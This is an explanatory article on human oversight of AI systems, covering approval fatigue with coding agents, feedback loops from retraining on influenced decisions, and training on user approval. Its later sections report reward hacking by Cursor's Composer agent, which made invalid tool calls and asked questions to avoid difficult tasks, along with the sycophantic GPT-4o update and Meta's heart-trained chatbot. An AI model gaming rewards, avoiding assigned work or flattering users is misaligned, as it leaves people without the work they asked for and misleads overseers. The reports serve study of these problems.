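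Careful reviewers can also miss a danger that the prompt doesn't reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so paying more attention to the prompt would not have helped much. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

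### Fatigue, deadlines and delegation

Approval logs don't record why someone approved, so researchers have also asked people directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
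| Sometimes skips or cuts short the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
| Has become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

Interviewees gave some of the reasons. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of the code. One practitioner instead became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

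About 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain greater privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do what they say, their attention declines mainly for routine requests. However, Anthropic's testers mostly approved a plainly dangerous command. People may overestimate how reliably they notice requests that need closer scrutiny.

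The survey relies on self-reports, and volunteers may have had stronger views than other users. It also asked people to look back instead of following them over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people became less careful than the 33.6% who admitted it. They also quote an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's prompts. A rise from 93% to 97% would mean that the rejection rate had fallen by more than half, but the users, the agent and the rules for when it asks for approval may all have changed in between.

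Some experienced users seem to change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another of Anthropic's analyses of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's steps to 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this pattern as oversight changing form rather than disappearing.

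Someone who watches the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may catch more mistakes than someone who answers every prompt. But experienced users may also give agents harder tasks, which would need more interruptions, and the figures don't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as enough evidence that a person wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. The clicks may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline. Hedwig makes a similar inference from a high approval rate, so a tired developer who approves requests without reading them could then get fewer requests.

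Long use of automation may weaken a reviewer's skill as well as their attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they need to take over. A clerk who only approves codes may gradually forget how to choose them. Mitchell and colleagues believe that AI agents have this effect on the people who supervise them, but their position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of its evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts.

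### Learning a machine's bias

Even attentive reviewers can change. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people start to share the bias of an AI system they work with.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and the network classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

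The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards sadness, it showed the same 3-point bias. It answered "more sad" every time when they trained it on random answers with that bias. The random answers had no other pattern to learn, so it could predict them best by always choosing the slightly more common one. An invoice assistant could do the same with a clerk who mostly guesses about boilers but chooses "Repairs and maintenance" slightly more often.

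New participants then worked with the biased network. They first judged faces without it, and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

They also learned the bias and applied it to new cases. They gave their first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, yet the share of "more sad" responses among these first answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the final block of trials.

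Another group worked with answers from other people and showed no reliable change (50.6% to 51.5%). One reason is that those answers were less biased than the network's. Another is that participants gave them less weight, switching in only 11% of disagreements. Labelling people's answers as coming from an AI raised that rate to 32%.

An algorithm can also make people more accurate. In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots in a moving cloud were heading to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their own estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points instead of 15.0. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high pulled their estimates up by about 2 points. In a longer version with only the biased algorithm, their bias reached about 5 points.

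Glickman and Sharot found that people believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. A clerk may therefore be a poor judge of whether an assistant has changed how the clerk codes invoices.

The effect may be weaker in accounting, where a clerk has time to look up the rules, than in judging faces in half a second. If it does occur in accounting, it undermines the previous section's assumption that a clerk who partly copies the score still has a fixed approval rate of their own. Hiding the score would then stop the copying without restoring the judgement the clerk had before working with the assistant.

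### Trust that changes when accuracy does not

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments to examine whether asking people to correct a system changes how much they trust it. The systems were right 80% of the time throughout.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether software had correctly found the human faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, and others also corrected the boxes the software had drawn around the faces. The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the software's choice of subject, and some also chose the words that best supported the answer.

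The type of feedback made no reliable difference to trust ratings in any of the three experiments. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust in the face task, but that result comes from the team's 2020 study, and the new ratings don't support it. Compared with the other participants, those who corrected the boxes believed the system had changed more for the worse. It made no reliable difference whether people thought the face-finding system was learning from them.

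Repeated use had a clearer effect. Over three rounds, people's estimates of the system's accuracy fell in the face task and rose in both text tasks. Estimates rose even among people who gave no feedback, so a feeling of having improved the system can't fully explain the change. The researchers had also excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the system's errors, so the people who came to think it was getting better in the text tasks had noticed most of its mistakes.

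Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that trust fell in the face task because the errors were obvious, and rose in the text tasks because the importance of a word is partly a matter of opinion. The experiments can't confirm this because the tasks also differed in other ways. The text software, for example, highlighted the words behind its answer, which may have made it more persuasive. If the suggestion is right, a clerk would lose trust in an assistant that coded boilers as stationery and gain trust in one that coded them as repairs, even if both made the same number of mistakes.

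### Earned trust and lost attention

Suppose the invoice assistant's approval rate rises over a year from 90.4%, as in the earlier example, to 94.4%. The clerk still approves 98% of the right codes. The assistant may have improved, or the clerk may have started to miss more mistakes:

| Out of 1,000 proposals | At the start | The assistant improves | The clerk pays less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
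| Right codes | 800 | 905 | 800 |
| Share of wrong codes the clerk approves | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Total approvals | 904 | 944 | 944 |
| Wrong codes approved | 120 | 57 | 160 |

The approval log is the same in both cases, so an assistant that learns from it would raise its confidence by the same amount, even though the number of wrong codes in the company's accounts falls by about half in one case and rises by a third in the other.

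Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, because reviewers may be paying less attention. This would help the company notice if the clerk had started approving invoices in two seconds. It would not show whether the clerk was wrong to do so, because people also read faster as they gain skill or when they have good reason to trust what they are reading. To find out, the company would have to check some codes independently or plant a few known errors.

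Reading less can be the right decision. Suppose a careful check costs £1 of the clerk's time, catches 40% of wrong codes, and saves £20 for each one it catches. Checking an invoice is then worth the cost only if the chance of a wrong code is above one in eight. The clerk should therefore check everything if the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, but could reasonably approve its codes unread if it is wrong 5% of the time. However, those unread approvals would not show whether the error rate was still 5%, and the log would look the same if it went back up to 20%.

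## Retraining on decisions the system has influenced

Most of the calculations so far have followed one score at a time, so careless approvals for the heating firm affected only that firm's score. Many systems instead retrain a whole model on all recent decisions, as Sage Intacct's does every 24 hours. Such a model may apply what it learns from boilers to lifts and air conditioning. Its proposals then influence the decisions used to train the next model.

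### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this process a general mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use that model. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced:

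θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here z is one case and ℓ is the loss. At a stable point, this step leaves the parameters unchanged, because the model already fits the data that its own use produces.

In a one-parameter model, the clerk partly follows the displayed score c, with λ at 0.2, and would approve 75% without seeing the score. The clerk therefore approves a share 0.6 + 0.2c. At each retraining, the assistant discards its old data and sets c to the latest approval rate. If c starts at 0.95, the clerk approves 79%, so the next score is 0.79. The scores after that are 0.758 and 0.752, and they settle at 0.75 because each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap. The counting rule corrects itself more slowly because it keeps every old verdict.

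### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss has a clear lowest point, so a small change in the data moves the best parameters only a little.

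Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. The example uses squared error, so β and γ are both 2, and ε is 0.2. The ratio is therefore 0.2, which matches the gap shrinking by four-fifths each round. With a ratio of 0.9, halving the gap could take about seven rounds.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In a medical version of one of the paper's examples, a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk of death is at least 50%. Treatment always works, and untreated patients always die. If the first model predicts death for everyone, all the patients are treated and survive. The retrained model then predicts that nobody will die, so the hospital treats nobody and every patient dies. The next model predicts death for everyone again, which restarts the cycle.

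The threshold causes the problem, because a tiny change in the prediction there completely changes what the hospital does. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that people often act on thresholds in medicine and education, so the theorem's assumption of smooth, weak influence is often false. The invoice loop also has thresholds. With the clerk who relaxed at a score of 0.70, it had two stable points instead of the one that the theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold. The theorem also assumes that the data include every case, and Valdrighi and colleagues show that missing labels can undermine its guarantee.

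Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can be stable no matter how people react to the predictions. In the example, the hospital could choose with equal probability between a model that predicts a risk of exactly one half and one that predicts slightly less. This mixture is stable because half of the patients would die, and no single prediction would fit the combined results better than one half. But the hospital could have saved everyone by treating them all.

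### Stable does not mean good

The theory also defines an optimal model, which is different from a stable point and has the lowest loss on the data it produces. In the clerk example, the optimal score is 0.833, at which the clerk approves 76.7% of the invoices. That score overstates the approval rate by almost 7 points, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The error is lower because the higher score makes the clerk's decisions easier to predict.

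Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must be close together when the model has little influence and the loss is sufficiently curved. But the result concerns only how well the models predict the clerk's verdicts, which may still be wrong.

Accuracy measured against real outcomes can be just as misleading. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. One predicts death, which may lead doctors to withdraw treatment and so make the prediction come true. The other predicts that a patient will return to hospital, which may prompt follow-up care that prevents it. The harmful model can therefore look more accurate than the helpful one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that an apparent decline in a model's performance after deployment may even be a sign that it is helping patients.

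### Does each round improve the decisions?

An accounting assistant can change which code the clerk records, but not which code is right. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, adapt performative prediction to this situation. In their setup, a firm deploys a model, people make decisions with its help, and the firm trains the next model to reproduce those decisions. The firm can measure how closely the model matches people's decisions, but not how often the model or the people are right.

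Let m be the quality of the model and h(m) the quality of the decisions that people make with its help. If the next model reproduces those decisions perfectly, then

mₜ₊₁ = h(mₜ)

On a graph of h(m) against m, the diagonal marks the points where people neither improve nor worsen the model's answers. The next model is better than the last where the curve is above the diagonal and worse where it is below. As with the approval curve earlier, the stable points are where the curve meets the diagonal. A continuous curve has at least one stable point. If it has several, the quality of the first model can determine where the process ends.

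Suppose a clerk corrects a share r of wrong codes but replaces a share w of right codes with wrong ones. Then

h(m) = (1 − w)m + r(1 − m)

and the stable point is r/(r + w). A careful clerk who corrects 40% of wrong codes and spoils 2% of right ones will gradually improve an assistant that starts at 80%. A careless clerk who corrects 10% and spoils 5% will gradually ruin one that starts at 90%:

| Share of codes the assistant gets right | With the careful clerk | With the careless clerk |
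|---|---|---|
| First model | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Second model | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| Third model | 90.1% | 83.5% |
| Fourth model | 92.3% | 81.0% |
| Stable point | 95.2% | 66.7% |

Whether accuracy rises or falls after retraining depends on the assistant as well as the clerk. If the careful clerk worked with an assistant that was right 98% of the time, the next model would be right only 96.8% of the time.

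These cases would be hard to distinguish by the number of corrections. The second models are almost equally good, but the careful clerk changes 7.2% of the codes and the careless one changes 5.7%. A manager who saw only those figures might conclude that the careless clerk's assistant needed less correction, when it was actually getting worse.

Sühr and colleagues recognise that a single curve is a simplification, because people may respond differently to two models of the same quality. In practice, trained models also reproduce people's decisions imperfectly, so reaching a stable point may take more rounds.

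### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of such a curve using the knapsack problem, in which people pick the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. They chose it because they needed a task with known best answers. Each participant had ten 18-item problems and three minutes for each. The researchers scored each answer's value as a percentage of the best possible value. The analysis included 1,289 of the 1,408 people who finished.

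Some participants worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%. People who saw the worst model's suggestions scored 89.4%, far above the model's own score but slightly below the 90.9% that a comparison group scored without help. That difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw the best model's suggestions scored 92.6%.

The curve was therefore well above the diagonal for poor models and almost touched it at 92%. At that point, people's improvement on the model was too small to distinguish from zero. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a firm could start with a model worse than unaided people and still reach an equilibrium of about 92%.

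That estimate depends heavily on the best model the researchers tested, and the experiment can't show what would happen with a better one. When they instead counted how often people found the exact best answer, they saw no stable point in the range they tested. They also ran only one round, which measured how people respond to models of different quality. They trained those models on optimal solutions rather than on people's answers, and didn't retrain any model on the results.

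Participants sometimes submitted an answer worth less than the suggestion, even though the screen showed both values. As the models improved, people followed their suggestions more often, but the changes people did make were more likely to make the answer worse. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised the whole curve. A clerk can't make that comparison, because an invoice doesn't show how correct each code is.

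Larger bonuses did not raise average scores, which stayed between 88.6% and 90% whether the researchers offered no bonus or a bonus of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. However, they varied the bonus only for people working without suggestions, and everyone received a reasonable basic payment.

### False alarms that become training labels

Researchers have studied repeated retraining more closely in hospital simulations. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used 31,269 intensive care records from Boston, covering more than two decades. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers imagined a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and a doctor who trusts the model switches the patient from treatment to palliative care. The patient then dies, which makes the wrong prediction look correct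 in the hospital's records.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, of whom 100 would die whatever the doctors did, and the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the other 900 (180 patients). If doctors always follow the model and those 180 patients die as a result, the records will show 280 deaths, 64% of them caused by the model's mistakes. If doctors follow only half of the wrong predictions, the share is still 47%.

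The simulation trained models on early records, let their false alarms change the labels of later patients, and retrained them repeatedly. When doctors always followed the model, the false-alarm rate kept rising from its starting level of 20%. One simple type of model classified more and more patients as dying, but its ranking of them hardly changed by the usual measure, which is the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived.

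When the labels were not contaminated, a model updated every year clearly beat a static model trained only on data up to 1997, but it did worse than the static model once the labels were contaminated.

Doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgement slowed the increase. Adam and colleagues also tried a rule that reduced doctors' trust when the false-alarm rate on the original records rose. The rule helped one type of model but not another, whose threshold had shifted in a way that made that rate look better.

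HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports a larger simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical care admissions. Retraining a model that predicted deaths reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it classified correctly, by 9 to 39%. No updating method the researchers tried worked in every situation.

### Which updates limited the damage

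The worst method in the 2020 simulation was to adjust the model using only the latest batch of patients. Refitting it each year on the previous year's patients was also among the worst, though earlier research on the same hospital had recommended this as the quickest way to adapt to new conditions. False alarms increased least when the model used all the data, including the original records, which no model had influenced.

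In the earlier clerk example, discarding old data helped because the old score was wrong and new verdicts brought it closer to the clerk's own judgement. In the hospital example, the old labels were right and the new ones were contaminated. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that using data from earlier rounds can make retraining converge faster and in more situations, but the quality of the stable point still depends on the labels.

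Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tested more of these choices on the hospital records and on datasets about income and credit. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changes a label. Frequent small updates did about as well as a few large ones when the model kept all its data, but did more damage when it trained only on a sliding window of recent data.

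The threshold also mattered. Choosing it to maximise the F1 score, a common accuracy measure, gave a false-alarm rate of 19% on the hospital records. A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 9% had a worse F1 score at first but performed better after several years of updates. A large neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler model, when the labels were clean and the data plentiful. With contaminated labels, the neural network deteriorated much faster because it could learn the mistakes more exactly.

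People's corrections were especially useful. In one comparison, a model had a false-alarm rate of 20%, but a random half of its false alarms were corrected and so did not change the labels. It stayed more accurate than a model with a stricter threshold and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Random corrections catch some mistakes the model is confident about, while a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones. In the invoice loop, the clerk doesn't see the confident mistakes because the system approves those invoices automatically.

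Three software methods could identify random label errors in the income data, but they had more difficulty with errors the model had caused. On the credit data, they did no better than chance at finding errors the model had caused. The most effective remedy on the hospital records was to leave out every new case that the model had predicted as positive.

### Few tests on deployed systems

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and few studies test systems that people use. One of the closest to such a test comes from St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used the CHARTwatch model since 2020 to warn staff when a patient may deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them.

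The main risk here comes from correct warnings. If staff prevent a patient's deterioration, the alert will look false in the records, and a retrained model may learn not to flag similar patients. Colacci and colleagues simulated retraining with realistic rates of effective treatment and found that each update changed the model's ranking performance by less than 2%, though the effect added up over time. This is much less alarming than the worst-case results, but the hospital did not test it by retraining the live model.

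Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* examines how treatment prompted by a model distorts the model's measured performance, but it assumes the rate of treatment. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that if an AI judge overlooks a certain omission in AI-written medical notes, and developers retrain the note-writing system on the judge's verdicts, the omission may become more common. The risk is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

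For commercial data, Adam and colleagues cite Nikhil Malik's 2020 retrospective analysis of Zillow, a property website that publishes house price estimates. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly when the estimates were too high.

Stopping all retraining would have drawbacks too. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared update schedules using several years of real hospital data. The average gap between predicted and observed admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with no retraining. The study did not account for how the model might influence later admissions, so it measures only the benefit of adapting to changes the model didn't cause.

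### Whether reviewers still add information

Retraining improves the invoice assistant only if the clerk corrects more codes than they spoil. If the assistant is right a fraction m of the time, and the clerk corrects a fraction r of wrong codes and spoils a fraction w of right ones, this means r(1 − m) > wm. This condition gets harder to meet as the assistant improves, because fewer mistakes are left to correct. A clerk who corrects 40% of wrong codes must spoil less than 10% of right ones when the assistant is right 80% of the time, but less than about 0.4% when it is right 99% of the time.

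The clerk therefore needs information the model lacks, such as what the site manager said about the boiler, because repeating the model's own answer adds no information. If r and w are both zero, the assistant stays as good or bad as it was at the start.

The curve can also move if the careful clerk's attention falls, as in the previous section. If they catch 20% of wrong codes instead of 40%, the stable point drops from 95.2% to 90.9%. An assistant that had reached the old level would then get worse, even though the clerk was still correcting some of its mistakes.

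Reviewers may contribute more if they learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Human–AI teams tended to do better in studies where participants learned the outcomes of their decisions, though the evidence is tentative. The AI's explanations were associated with better results when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't.

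Reviewers also differ. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of AI suggestions. Their attitudes towards AI predicted their success better than their demographics did. Two companies using the same assistant could therefore have different curves and end up with different models after retraining.

Even within one company, r and w can vary with the type of invoice. The careful clerk may correct 40% of wrong codes overall but believe that every new boiler is a repair. For boilers, r is 0 and w is 1, so the clerk changes every correct boiler code to a wrong one. After one round of retraining, the assistant would code every boiler wrongly, though its overall accuracy could still rise.

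## Training a model to win approval

So far, the invoice assistant has mostly predicted or copied the clerk's decisions. Some developers go further and train a model to make whatever proposals earn approval. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with the highest rewards.

Training can raise the approval rate in the earlier formula by increasing π, the share of proposals that are right, or f, the rate at which reviewers approve wrong ones.

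Replacing a wrong proposal with a right one raises its chance of approval by s − f, where s is the rate at which reviewers approve right proposals and f is the rate at which they approve wrong ones. For the clerk who approves 98% of right proposals and 60% of wrong ones, the gain is 38 percentage points. But suppose the same clerk approves the wrong code, "Repairs and maintenance", for 95% of new boilers and would approve the correct code, "Building equipment", for only 70%. The correct code is 25 percentage points less likely to be approved, so training pushes the assistant towards the wrong one.

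### The reward in Cursor's code completion

Cursor's completion model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, shows how this training works. Suppose the company wants to display a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues explain that it could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

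0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 15% chance loses 0.10, so the model does better by staying silent. To set a different threshold t, the company would use a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

The model doesn't have to calculate p. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

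E[R × ∇ log P(a | x)]

Here x is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, P is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward. ∇ log P is the change in θ that would make the action more likely, so a positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely.

For example, suppose the model shows a suggestion half the time, and a single parameter sets this probability through the logistic formula. The parameter's average change is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 × (p − 0.25), which is +0.0375 if p is 40% and −0.025 if p is 15%. After many updates, the model will almost always show the suggestion with p at 40% and hardly ever show the one with p at 15%, which will then receive almost no more verdicts.

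The calculation works only with data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can work out the next update. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative and programmers gave the two models the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. With an old accept rate of, say, 30%, the figures would be:

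| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Programmers would benefit from seeing about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions, but the results don't show whether the accepted code was any better. Under the simplified reward, a suggestion with a hidden bug earns the same 0.75 as a correct one.

### Short suggestions are easier to accept

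GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that the filter hid any suggestion that scored below 15% on a logistic regression with 11 inputs, according to Jackson and colleagues. One input was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion.

Predicting acceptance can be a good way to decide when to interrupt someone. In *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. Their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a model that predicts the decision before the suggestion appears, with 92% accuracy on a balanced dataset.

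Choosing which suggestion to show is a different problem. Suppose a model can write a seven-line function, and each line has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The first line alone is right 90% of the time, but all seven are right only 48% of the time. If the programmer accepts only fully correct suggestions, then under Cursor's simplified reward, the whole function earns an average of 0.23, while seven separate one-line suggestions earn 4.55 in total. The programmer gets little more from the seven suggestions and has to check and accept each one. (Cursor's actual reward takes account of a suggestion's size, which should reduce this problem.)

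Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 Python problems that had known solutions. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on programmers' decisions to predict which version programmers would be most likely to accept. When the model was given at least the first line of the solution, the version that scored highest contained no more than the first fifth of the code for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, so the test can't show how large the bias would be in another product.

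GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in October 2025, describes a similar problem in Copilot. The company originally built Copilot to achieve the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. A new model increased that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning had the opposite problem and produced long completions padded with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

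For another Copilot model, which suggests the next edit, GitHub uses an automatic grader with explicit criteria for a bad suggestion. This lets the company penalise faults that programmers might accept, provided it has anticipated them.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In a smaller dataset from 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues predicted decisions with 62% accuracy from the code and recent activity, and with 84% accuracy when they also knew what the programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking about the code. A reward based on acceptance therefore partly reflects whether the suggestion came at a convenient moment.

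### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and checks it against a set of tests. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

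The company ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit remains is a better measure than whether the programmer accepted it, because the programmer has had time to find faults, although edits with unnoticed bugs also remain.

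Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. One involved the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor closed this loophole by treating the invalid calls as failures.

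The other loophole, mentioned earlier, let the model put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Without that correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Both loopholes rewarded the model for avoiding difficult work. A reward of zero for doing nothing makes sense in code completion, because the programmer can carry on typing, but it encourages an agent to avoid the job it was asked to do.

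Cursor explains that longer tasks are also difficult to train on because one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. To address this when training a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a written hint where the mistake occurred and trained the model towards the response it gave with the hint.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people supply the feedback. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will notice that something is wrong. Each attempt to cheat then becomes a kind of bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that this depends on the reward capturing what users want.

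The argument is reasonable for faults that users notice and object to. It applies less well to hidden bugs or to answers that people like but that are bad for them. Even the drop in editing, which users could see, was discovered because the company was monitoring how often the model edited code.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering people when they need correction or honest advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

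OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Changing how much ratings count can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on expected ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count half as much as the main reward, the correction has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.4.

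OpenAI's usual tests mostly gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called a mistake.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

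This case weakens the claim that real users will expose a bad reward. Users in the initial test helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. Wider use revealed the problem within days, but only after the update had reached everyone. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over this kind of concern even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy.

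### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used past reactions to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would get a heart. The reward model then supplies the reward during training, so developers don't need a person to judge every attempt.

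The researchers combined this reward with existing ones for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
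| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts was clear for the heavier weight. For the lighter weight, the 95% confidence interval ran from less than 1% to almost 19%. Safety scores fell in both versions.

Goodbyes became more common because people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

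The reward model predicted hearts very well. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

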